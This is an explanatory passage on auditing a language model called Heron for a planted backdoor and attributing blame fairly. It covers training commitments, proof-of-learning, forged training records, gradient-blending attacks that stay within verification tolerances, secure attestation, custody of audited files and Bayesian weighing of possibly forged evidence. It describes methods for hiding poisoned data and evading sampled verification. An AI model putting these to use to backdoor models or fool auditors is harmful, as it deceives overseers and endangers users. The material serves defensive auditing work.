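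The commitment would expose poisoned files that an intruder or employee adds to Northgate's archive after training for investigators to find. It would not expose poison that Northgate had collected before making the commitment, because the commitment would include it. A proof that a file is absent covers only that exact file, since a copy with one extra space has a different hash. Northgate could also commit to clean data but train on something else, so the commitment needs a link to the training itself.

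### Code and random numbers

The next record covers the training program, its settings and the *random seed*, the number a computer uses to generate all its other "random" numbers. These determine the starting weights and the order of the data. The order matters because an attacker who controls it can teach a model behaviours that are not in the training data, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) recount in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

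Writing down the random numbers afterwards does not exclude Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor, since the doctored numbers pass for honest ones. They suggest that the verifier could supply the randomness, that the trainer could prove it had sampled correctly, or that several parties could generate the numbers together. Northgate and an outside body could do the last of these in three steps:

1. Northgate picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to it.
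2. The outside body publishes a number of its own.
3. Northgate reveals its number, and both sides hash the two numbers together to get the seed.

Neither side can steer the result alone. For this to work, the logged program must derive all its random numbers from the seed in a standard way.

A program can be harmful even if its log is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a developer might submit code whose unusual behaviour a verifier would not notice when rerunning it, so someone also has to read the code. Randomising the order of the data defeats attacks that rely on a particular sequence, but it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training.

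### Checkpoints and recomputed steps

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues proposed that a developer keep a series of these as evidence that it had really trained a model. Later researchers also use the term *proof-of-training*. According to *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the developer hands over the training data, the weights at regular intervals and a list of which examples it used in each interval. The verifier loads a checkpoint W, repeats the training on the listed examples and obtains weights W′. It accepts the interval if

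distance(W′, W_next) ≤ δ

where W_next is the developer's next checkpoint and δ is a tolerance.

The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change the result. A machine that keeps seven digits gets 0 for (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000, but 1 for (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1. Graphics processors often use whichever order is fastest at that moment.

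Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this noise by repeating training steps on small models. For one image classifier, the results differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of processor and 10⁻⁷ on a different type. Forcing a fixed order of calculation removed the difference on the same type but increased it to 10⁻⁶ on the other. Less precise number formats, which developers use to save time, increased the noise by up to a thousand times.

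A badly chosen tolerance can make an innocent developer look guilty. In Suliman and colleagues' example, a verifier measures noise of 10⁻⁸ on its own processor and uses that as the limit. An honest developer who trained on a different type of processor would then fail with a difference of 10⁻⁶.

### Forged training records

If the tolerance is too generous, a forger can hide in it. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, describe a thief who has only the finished weights M and wants a training history for them. They write each recorded step as

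Mᵢ₊₁ = Mᵢ + Δᵢ + zᵢ

where Δᵢ is the change produced by training and zᵢ is hardware noise of at most B. The thief starts with random weights and makes a series of checkpoints, each slightly closer to M and less than B from the one before. He then claims to have trained with a minuscule learning rate. When the verifier repeats a step, Δᵢ is almost zero for any data, so the whole distance between the two checkpoints passes as noise.

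In another attack, the thief adds a term to the training formula that pulls the weights towards M. The verifier can then reproduce the steps exactly, and may not notice the extra term if the thief submits the algorithm as a finished program. If the verifier is not allowed to see the training data, the thief can record points on a straight line between random weights and M. He can also train backwards from M to the starting weights using wrong labels.

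Chang and colleagues propose a test that works without the original data. The verifier constructs artificial data that would produce the recorded training steps, trains new models on it and measures their accuracy on real examples. The verifier then accepts as genuine whichever competing record yields the most accurate models. The test suits disputes over who trained a model but is less useful for disputes over a backdoor. The analysis assumes that a forger wants to use fewer resources than honest training would require, but a developer hiding sabotage, or a state framing a developer, might willingly use more. A genuine record can also include a few poisoned steps.

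*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) had already identified imprecise tolerances as a weakness. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, set theirs by repeating honest training on several types of processor. They compare gradients instead of weights and look at the whole spread of differences, because a single distance can hide a large change to a few weights. To test this, they had a dishonest training service blend in a second gradient:

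G = G_normal + λ G_target

The second gradient pushes the model towards a wrong answer on a chosen input, and the attacker makes λ as large as the verifier's test allows. The table shows how often the model then gave that wrong answer. Each column is for a different number of training steps between checkpoints.

| Model and test | Every step | Every 100 steps | Every 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
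| Qwen3-4B, distance between weights | 0% | 13% | 100% |
| BERT, distance between weights | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet, distance between weights | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| All three, Su and colleagues' gradient test | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The new test wrongly rejected at most 1.1 per cent of honest intervals, even when Su and colleagues reused a tolerance measured under other conditions. It does not cover attacks on the optimiser's stored state, and a substantial change of model or hardware could make the tolerance wrong. Poison in the declared data would pass, because an honest rerun on the same data would give the same result.

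Su and colleagues save effort by repeating only a random sample of intervals, which they draw after the training service has committed to its checkpoints. If they check 5 per cent of the intervals and the service cheated in only one, they have a 5 per cent chance of catching it. That gap can be serious, because in one of their experiments without verification, tampering with 100 of 10,000 steps changed the chosen answer for all ten targets. They therefore require the service to put down a deposit that it loses if caught. This may deter a business, but it is unlikely to deter a state.

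### Different data, nearly the same step

Even a record with genuine checkpoints may list the wrong data. In ordinary training, each step uses the average gradient of a small batch of b examples:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η/b) Σ ∇L(xᵢ)

Here η is the learning rate and L is the model's error on an example. Different batches can have almost the same average gradient. Thudi and colleagues used this to *forge* batches. They left the checkpoints unchanged, sampled many batches that omitted a certain example, and chose the one that best reproduced the recorded step. They concluded that a series of checkpoints cannot formally prove that a developer did not use a particular example.

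This weakens a denial, because if Northgate had trained Heron on the "kestrel build" files, it could replace them in the record with harmless ones and claim never to have used them.

Such a forgery often leaves a detectable error. Suliman and colleagues tested published forging methods on models with up to 5.7 million weights. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the hardware noise in the two more precise number formats and about 100 times the noise in the least precise. Replacing one example in a hundred was much harder to detect, and in the least precise format the error was sometimes no larger than the noise.

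It is harder to check a denial of training on a few documents than on a whole dataset, and a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. But to hide an example, a forger must replace it every time it occurs in training. Early on, when the model still gets the example badly wrong, the example produces a large gradient that is hard to imitate. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that forged batches need an unusual mix of data, which a statistical test could reveal.

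### Recording and proving the training as it happens

A developer has less opportunity to forge batches if a separate program records them during training. Liu and Sharma built such a system (*Training Witnesses*, 2026). For every update, it records a hash of the data and a short summary of the weights before and after. It signs each entry and includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain. It also repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates. The verifier can ask whether the developer used a particular text.

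In tests that spread the changes evenly over the training run, the system almost always detected data added, removed or swapped in the amounts needed for effective poisoning. If someone made all the changes in ten updates, repeating 1 per cent of the updates would catch at least one of the ten only about 10 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the recording program, although it runs on the developer's own computers.

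*PoTS* (2025) instead has an outside auditor check steps during training, to catch an attack as early as possible. This wouldn't help a developer who needs to defend a model it has already finished.

A *zero-knowledge proof* requires less trust. It lets a developer prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the committed material. Northgate could use this to prove, without revealing its data, that no training document contains "kestrel build". The proof would also cover documents that differ slightly from the accuser's files.

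Producing such proofs is slow. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by training only a small adapter, but proving 10,000 training steps would still take 47 to 87 hours at its reported speeds. Checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second. The table compares three methods.

| Method | What was trained | Added cost | What a judge must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
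| Su and colleagues: repeating 5% of the intervals | 25 million weights of Qwen3-4B | 14% more computation | That most members of the checking committee are honest |
| Liu and Sharma: signed record of every update | A model with 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | That nobody tampered with the recording program |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*: zero-knowledge proof of every step | A small adapter | 17 to 31 seconds per step | The cryptography and its implementation |

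Another kind of proof takes less computation and certifies only the result. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a certificate that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation required doesn't depend on the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) explains that such a proof prevents a developer from swapping in other weights or claiming a score that the committed weights don't reach. But a backdoored model can score just as well as a clean one if none of the inputs contains the trigger.

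### Signed weights

When training ends, Northgate can sign the final weights together with the commitments to the data, code and seed. Checking the signature reveals whether the file was swapped afterward, but it doesn't show that Northgate's data was clean, and a model that an employee backdoored during training would still get a valid signature. Publishing every signature in an append-only log would help Northgate notice one made with a stolen key.

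Signing a model is the easiest of these safeguards. A computer that hashes one gigabyte a second can hash a 140-gigabyte model in less than two and a half minutes, and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has offered a free tool for signing models since 2025. A signature protects only people who check it, and those who downloaded the fake OpenAI model in 2026 would also have needed to know whose signature to expect.

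### The model that customers use

A signed file doesn't show what runs on the developer's servers. A developer could give the auditor a clean model and serve customers a different one, and a developer that hasn't done this may find it hard to prove. An auditor who has the file can run it, send the same prompts to the public service through ordinary customer accounts, and compare the answers. This would catch a crude substitution, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the prompts.

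*Attestation* by secure hardware gives stronger evidence. A protected part of the processor hashes the software and weights as they load and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor compares that hash with the hash of the file she tested. The attestation should also cover the system prompt and any program that routes requests to different models, since either can change the answers while the weights stay the same.

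Su and colleagues find the efficiency of secure hardware appealing but call it an incomplete basis for trust, because recent research has found ways to attack AI systems that run on it. The developer often physically controls the machines, so it has more chances to interfere than an outsider does. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a committed model produced a given answer without relying on the hardware, but someone has to compute a proof for each answer. A provider's signature on a reply identifies who sent it, but proving which model wrote it also requires one of these methods.

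### Custody of audited copies

During an audit, both sides have an opportunity to tamper. If the auditor reports a backdoor, Northgate may say that she inserted it, and she may say that Northgate has since replaced the model. They can prevent most of this dispute with a procedure agreed in advance:

1. Before any test, Northgate and the auditor each compute the hash of the file and sign a dated note of the result.
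2. Northgate, the auditor and an independent custodian each keep an encrypted copy, which nobody can open alone.
3. The auditor tests a separate working copy and checks its hash at the start of each session. If she fine-tunes it or attaches an adapter, she saves the result as a new file with its own hash.
4. A log records who opened which copy, when and for what purpose. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, and all three parties keep the latest hash.

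Hashing the file before the tests is the most important step. A hash taken afterward can show that the file hasn't changed since then, but not whether someone changed it earlier.

For the second step, the parties can split the encryption key K. A program that none of them controls picks a random number a and computes

f(x) = K + ax

modulo a large prime number. It gives f(1) to Northgate, f(2) to the auditor and f(3) to the custodian, and then erases K and a. One value reveals nothing about K, but any two are enough. Northgate and the auditor, for example, can calculate K = 2f(1) − f(2). If Northgate refuses to cooperate after a damaging report, the auditor and the custodian can still open a sealed copy and repeat the test in front of a judge. Two dishonest parties could do the same in secret, so the custodian should have no stake in the outcome.

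Northgate may object that every extra copy of Heron increases the risk of theft. In that case, the working copy can stay on Northgate's premises, on attested hardware that the auditor controls remotely, while the custodian keeps a second log. The auditor would then depend on Northgate for access, so the agreement should state what happens if Northgate cuts off that access before she finishes.

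## Weighing evidence that may have been forged

Good records rule out some forgeries but rarely all of them, so a judge still has to decide how much weight to give a finding. The judge can use probability theory to include the risk of forgery in that decision.

### The likelihood ratio when framing is possible

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. A judge multiplies the odds of guilt before seeing the evidence by this ratio to get the odds afterward. If nobody forged evidence, the ratio for an alarm from a backdoor scanner would be the scanner's detection rate divided by its false-positive rate. But the scanner may also flag an innocent developer's model because someone framed the developer.

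Let E be the evidence, such as an alarm from the scanner, and let f be the chance that an innocent developer has been framed. Then

P(E | innocent) = f · P(E | framed) + (1 − f) · P(E | natural)

where P(E | natural) is the chance of a false alarm when nobody has forged anything. The likelihood ratio is therefore

LR = P(E | guilty) / [f · P(E | framed) + (1 − f) · P(E | natural)]

Suppose that 1 per cent of developers like Northgate plant backdoors. The scanner flags 90 per cent of guilty developers' models and 1 per cent of innocent developers' models that nobody has tampered with. If f is zero, the ratio is 0.9/0.01, or 90. A flag then raises the odds of guilt from 1:99 to 90:99, which is a probability of about 48 per cent.

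Now suppose that f is 2 per cent and that a forger's work sets off the scanner 95 per cent of the time. The ratio falls to 0.9/(0.019 + 0.0098), or about 31, and the probability of guilt to about 24 per cent. Among 10,000 developers, the scanner flags 90 of the 100 guilty ones. It also flags 97 of the 9,702 innocent developers whom nobody has framed and about 188 of the 198 whom someone has, so forgeries cause half of all the alarms.

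A better scanner helps less than one might expect. If it never gave a natural false alarm, the probability of guilt would rise only to about 32 per cent, because it would still flag the framed developers. The ratio can never exceed

P(E | guilty) / [f · P(E | framed)]

which is about 47 in this example. Any single kind of evidence has such a ceiling, and only a lower chance of successful forgery can raise it.

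| Chance that an innocent developer has been framed (f) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt | Probability of guilt with no natural false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 48% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 82 | 45% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 61 | 38% | 66% |
| 1% | 46 | 32% | 49% |
| 2% | 31 | 24% | 32% |
| 5% | 16 | 14% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% | 9% |

Nobody can look up f, and the lack of known cases doesn't make it zero. A judge has to estimate f from who had the access and motive to forge this kind of evidence, and should show how the conclusion changes over a range of values of f.

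It can be easier to work backwards from the required confidence. Suppose a judge wants to be 95 per cent sure before naming Northgate, and starts from a prior probability of 1 per cent. The evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 1,900. Even a scanner without natural false alarms could reach that only if f were below about 1 in 2,000. The judge can therefore see that a scanner's alarm isn't enough without knowing f exactly.

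The risk of framing matters less when there is already good reason for suspicion. With a prior probability of 50 per cent, raising f from zero to 2 per cent lowers the probability of guilt only from 99 to 97 per cent. But that prior has to come from evidence that the same forger could not have planted.

### Repeating a test on the same file

Repeating the test removes random errors, but a backdoor that someone planted in the file will be there in every run. Suppose the runs are independent, with the rates given above and f at 2 per cent. Two positive results raise the probability of guilt from 24 to about 31 per cent, but after ten out of ten it falls back to about 23 per cent. A forger can test his backdoor on the scanner beforehand, so in this example it produces a positive result more reliably than a real one does, and an unbroken series of positives is slightly more typical of a forgery.

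Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in police line-ups. In their example, a witness at an unbiased line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent. At a biased line-up, witnesses pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time whether or not he is guilty. If 1 per cent of line-ups are biased and the prior probability of guilt is 50 per cent, a judge can never be 95 per cent certain of guilt, however many witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues see the same reasoning in a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant whom all its judges voted to condemn.

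The calculation assumes that a biased line-up affects every witness. This simplifies police practice, since officers may run some line-ups properly and others badly, but it fits a poisoned file well.

### Evidence that needs a separate forgery

A second kind of evidence raises the ceiling if the forger would have to do something else to fake it. Suppose a cloud company's records show that a Northgate manager approved the poisoned files. The judge thinks such a record would turn up in half of the cases where the developer is guilty, and in 1 per cent of natural false alarms. To fake it, a forger would have to break into another company, so the judge expects to see it in only 5 per cent of framings. The two pieces of evidence together have a likelihood ratio of

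(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.01)

or about 430, and the probability of guilt rises to 81 per cent. If the forger's original break-in had also given him control of the approval record, so that it would turn up in half of the framings too, the probability would be only about 32 per cent.

*A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010) reaches a similar result for testimony. It defines a "lie factor" as the chance that a witness reports something when it is false, divided by the chance that the witness reports it when it is true. The report's likelihood ratio cannot exceed the inverse of the lie factor, however conclusive the reported fact would be. If the lie factor is 1 in 1,000, a fact that would multiply the odds of guilt by a million multiplies them by only about 1,000. Ten separate facts that each multiply the odds by ten lose almost none of their weight at the same lie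 factor, and together they can multiply the odds by about ten billion.

That comparison works only if nobody could have faked all ten together. D'Agostini also points out that a second medical test must use a different principle of measurement to be independent, and that using another laboratory isn't enough. A scanner and a dated payment record would meet this requirement, but two scanners that both search for triggers would not. Separate traces also let an investigator look for mismatches like the one that exposed the copied header in Olympic Destroyer.

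### Blame as a strategic choice

The formula treats f as a fixed number, but forgers choose their targets and react to how judges reason. Two game-theoretic models of cyberattacks describe parts of this behaviour.

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, model an attacker and a victim. The attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame it in public. The attacker may or may not be vulnerable, which means that blame would hurt it. Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain g, while blaming an invulnerable one costs it C, for example in reputation. Staying silent costs it n, for example through public anger. A victim that doesn't know whether the attacker is vulnerable should blame it if the probability that it is exceeds

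v* = (C − n) / (g + C)

With invented values of C = 10, g = 5 and n = 1, this threshold is 60 per cent. If public anger makes silence more harmful to the government and raises n to 7, the threshold drops to 20 per cent. Someone who wants a government to blame Northgate could therefore stir up public anger instead of improving the forgery.

In this model, better attribution rarely helps the victim prevent attacks. An invulnerable attacker always attacks, and a vulnerable one attacks even when it expects to be blamed, if its gain exceeds the harm from being blamed. Edwards and colleagues also find that it can be rational to tolerate an attack, and that a third party can end a peace between two others. If the victim wrongly believes its rival attacked, it blames the rival, which may then strike back. However, the model leaves out a victim that blames someone it knows to be innocent, so it doesn't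 cover a dishonest auditor.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, include several potential attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees an unreliable signal of whether an attack happened and who did it, and decides whom to punish. It benefits from punishing the right party and loses from punishing the wrong one, so it acts only when it is sure enough. For a signal that never appears without an attack, its belief that party i is responsible is

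p(i) · π(i) / [p(1) · π(1) + … + p(n) · π(n)]

Here p(i) is how likely party i is to attack when it can, and π(i) is the chance that its attack produces this signal.

Suppose party A attacks at 40 per cent of its opportunities and party B at 10 per cent. A signal that points to A follows 80 per cent of A's attacks and, because B imitates A, 60 per cent of B's. A defender who sees this signal will be 84 per cent sure that A is responsible. If A attacked as rarely as B, the defender would be 57 per cent sure, and would not punish A if it required 70 per cent certainty.

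B is therefore safer when A is aggressive, so it attacks more often. The model still has a single equilibrium, meaning only one combination of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own strategy. When Baliga and colleagues let one attacker imitate the others, that attacker prefers to imitate those that are more aggressive or easier to detect, identify or imitate, other things being equal.

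Olympic Destroyer is one example of malware that contained forged evidence. GhostNet, a spying operation uncovered in 2009, came from computers in China, but its investigators considered whether another state had run it from there to mislead them. A bad reputation attracts impostors, and it also makes a guilty party's denial more believable.

The prior probability of guilt and f may therefore rise together. If Northgate had a record of misconduct, a judge might raise the prior from 1 to 10 per cent. If f stayed at 2 per cent, the probability of guilt after the scanner's alarm would be 78 per cent. If the record also made Northgate such an attractive scapegoat that f rose to 20 per cent, the probability would be 34 per cent.

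Baliga and colleagues also show that better information can encourage attacks. In the table, the examples from model audits are inferences from their results.

| Change in the defender's information | Effect on attacks | Example in model audits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Fewer | Testing scanners on more clean models |
| Missing an attack instead of blaming the wrong party | Fewer | Naming nobody when the author is unclear |
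| Detecting more attacks whose authors are hard to identify | Can increase | A scanner that finds more backdoors but gives no clue to who planted them |
| Making an already convincing signal more certain | Can increase | Finding a perfect mark of one saboteur that is often absent |

Surprisingly, a new way to identify an attacker can lead to more attacks. In a numerical example, an attacker strikes at 25 per cent of its opportunities. The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses, but finds it in only a quarter of attacks. When the code is missing, the defender now suspects a false alarm and punishes less often, so the attack rate rises to 33 per cent. Similarly, auditors who come to expect a signed confession in an engineer's email may wrongly dismiss cases without one.

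Baliga and colleagues find that a defender can lower every attacker's rate of attack by committing in advance to how it will respond to each signal. Under the best commitment, the defender may punish less harshly after a very ambiguous signal than it would have without committing.

Their model concerns states that want to avoid punishment for their own attacks. Someone who frames Northgate to win its customers would choose the target for a different reason. The results also assume that attackers know how reliable the defender's signals are, which is plausible for published scanners but less so for secret ones.

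### Fixing the tests and limiting what examiners know

An auditor can make the same kind of commitment before testing a model. She would write down the model file's hash, the scanners, the target outputs, the number of prompts and the threshold for an alarm, then publish a hash of the plan. Without that plan, she could lower the threshold after seeing Heron's score and not notice she had done it. She may still follow up an unexpected result, but she should label it as a lead in her report and test it again on new prompts.

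Forensic scientists have measured how expectations affect such judgements. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners saw pairs of prints they had judged before. The examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgements when the researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. A systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025), found evidence of confirmation bias in 29 studies covering 14 forensic disciplines.

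The Forensic Science Regulator, which oversees the quality of forensic science in England and Wales, warns in its guidance *Cognitive bias effects relevant to forensic science examinations* that subjective assessments and comparisons are open to unconscious bias. *Biased and Biasing* (2025), a paper on how bias spreads through the justice system, advises keeping irrelevant context from decision-makers as far as possible. Yet the paper reports that more than 40 per cent of formal requests for fingerprint examination mention whether the suspect has a criminal record.

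*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (2023) draws on work by the US National Commission on Forensic Science to give a rule for what an examiner should know. Information is relevant to the task if it changes how probable the observations are under one of the competing explanations. An auditor who learns that someone compressed Heron's weights before the test should take this into account, because compression can change a model's answers. She doesn't need to know about Northgate's lawsuit with a competitor, because it doesn't affect what the scanner would show for a clean or a backdoored model.

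*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) summarises a mathematical analysis by Bill Thompson showing that irrelevant information can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it leads examiners to accept weaker matches. This answers the objection that context makes examiners more accurate. The judge can still consider the lawsuit when estimating the prior probability and f, but if the auditor also lets it influence her reading of the scanner, the final decision will count it twice.

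These studies concern people who compare fingerprints and other traces. A program that counts missing password checks has no expectations that could bias its count, but people choose the prompts and decide which odd answers deserve attention. Auditing agents also change what they do after reading someone else's summary.

Some context is part of the evidence. An auditor can't test "kestrel build" without reading the word that points to the Kestrel team. She can avoid some of the problem by recording her conclusions about the behaviour before anyone tells her what the name means. Forensic scientists call this order of work *linear sequential unmasking*, in which they examine and document the evidence before learning about the suspect.

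### Blind controls

The auditor should also test clean models without knowing which ones they are. A coordinator could give her Heron and 19 clean models, all fine-tuned from the same public model and labelled only with code numbers. The coordinator would add a few models with known backdoors, so that an auditor who calls every model clean would also fail. Before the tests, the coordinator would publish a commitment to the list that links each number to a model.

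If the auditor flags Heron and none of the 19 clean models, the result is fairly informative, because if Heron were no different from them, a single alarm would fall on it only one time in 20. But 19 clean models, like the 13 in Microsoft's test, are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. To support a rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the auditor would need to test about 300 clean models and flag none.

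The coordinator must hide more than the file names, because a language model may give its own name or have a recognisable style. The auditor should therefore say afterwards whether she guessed which model was Heron. Her instructions must also allow for the possibility that no model has a backdoor, unlike those given to the agents in *AuditBench*.

Blind controls mainly measure natural false alarms. They also make it harder for a dishonest auditor to frame Northgate, because he doesn't know which model to accuse. They don't protect against a backdoor that someone else put into the file before it reached the coordinator.

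### A second team with its own copy

To address that risk, a second team should get its own copy of Heron directly from Northgate, check it against the official hash and scan it. Suppose that three quarters of the chance of a forged alarm comes from forgers who alter a copy. If the official file also triggers the alarm, those forgeries are ruled out, and in the example with f at 2 per cent the probability of guilt rises from 24 to about 38 per cent. A third scan of the original download would add much less.

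The second team shouldn't know what the first one found. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) describes a firearms examiner who wrongly reported a match in a proficiency test. A colleague from the same laboratory, who knew the result, confirmed it without further discussion. The paper also cites the only study of such verification in firearms examination, which used real casework from Europe. In that study, the odds that the second examiner would disagree were five times higher when they didn't know the first examiner's conclusion. The difference was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. A well-known laboratory's finding should therefore go to the second team without the laboratory's name.

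Learning about other evidence can affect witnesses as well as experts. According to *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* (2023), witnesses who heard that an innocent suspect had confessed withdrew statements supporting his alibi. A Northgate employee who reads that auditors have "proved" sabotage may likewise begin to doubt a true memory of how the team prepared the data, so investigators should interview employees before the finding becomes public.

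A team that knows nothing about the trigger may never find it, so the coordinator can run the test in two stages. The team first searches freely and records its results. It then receives 20 phrases, including "kestrel build", and tests each the same number of times. If it finds missing password checks only after "kestrel build", it has confirmed the behaviour without being told what to expect.

### Who gains, and the developer's reply

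Someone other than the technical examiners should investigate who gains from the finding. Motive alone is weak evidence, because Northgate's competitors would benefit just as much from a true finding as from a false one. What a person knew and did before the discovery is more informative:

- Who supplied the file or suggested the phrase, and how did they come to know it?
- Did anyone prepare a press release, place a bet on Northgate's shares or approach its customers before the auditor had a result?
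- Who had the access needed for this particular forgery?
- Has the same source made other accusations, and did they hold up?

An innocent whistleblower may also have known the phrase early, so a suspicious answer is a reason to look for other evidence. The judge can raise or lower f based on the answers, and should do so before learning how much the change would affect the result.

Northgate should have a chance to reply before the auditor names it. It needs the file's hash, the prompts, the settings, the evidence for each claim and a fixed deadline. It might recognise an altered copy within an hour, but it could need weeks to search its training data. The auditor should print the reply in the report and answer any specific objections there. The auditor should be able to publish even if Northgate doesn't respond.

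If customers are in danger, the auditor can warn them immediately that Heron sometimes leaves out password checks. They can protect themselves without knowing who caused the fault, so the auditor can wait for the reply before deciding who is to blame.

### Wording for each level of proof

A report should not go beyond the last claim the auditor has established. The Forensic Science Regulator treats communication as a separate matter and sets out its principles and expectations for interpreting and presenting findings in *Forensic science activities* (2026).

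The table applies the five claims in a finding to Heron. Identity always comes first because, without a matching hash, the report can only describe "a file offered under the name Heron". The facts in the last three rows are invented.

| Where the finding stops | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | "The auditors tested a file whose hash matches Northgate's release of Heron. It left out a password check in 91 of 100 programs when the request contained 'kestrel build', and in 2 of 100 when it did not. The auditors do not know whether anyone caused this deliberately." |
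| Insertion | "Somebody probably put this behaviour into Heron. Its training data included 20 files that pair the phrase with a missing password check, and the behaviour disappeared when Northgate retrained the model without them. The auditors do not know who wrote the files or whether Northgate was aware of them." |
| Author | "A contractor working for Northgate probably added the files. Northgate's logs and separate records at a cloud company both show his account doing so, and he was logged in from his usual computer. The auditors do not know whether he understood what the files would do." |
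| Intent | "The contractor probably meant to create a hidden weakness. In messages written before the training, which two outside companies hold, he described the phrase and its purpose. The auditors found no evidence that Northgate's managers knew." |

The title and the press release should not go beyond the findings. "Heron omits password checks after a particular phrase" suits the first row, but "Northgate planted a backdoor in Heron" would be wrong for every row, even the last.

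A report that goes beyond behaviour should also state the auditors' assumptions about forgery. With the figures from the scanner example, it could read: "The auditors estimate that, if Northgate is innocent, the chance that it has been framed is between 0.5 and 5 per cent. On that assumption, the scanner's alarm is between 16 and 61 times more probable if Northgate planted a backdoor than if it did not."
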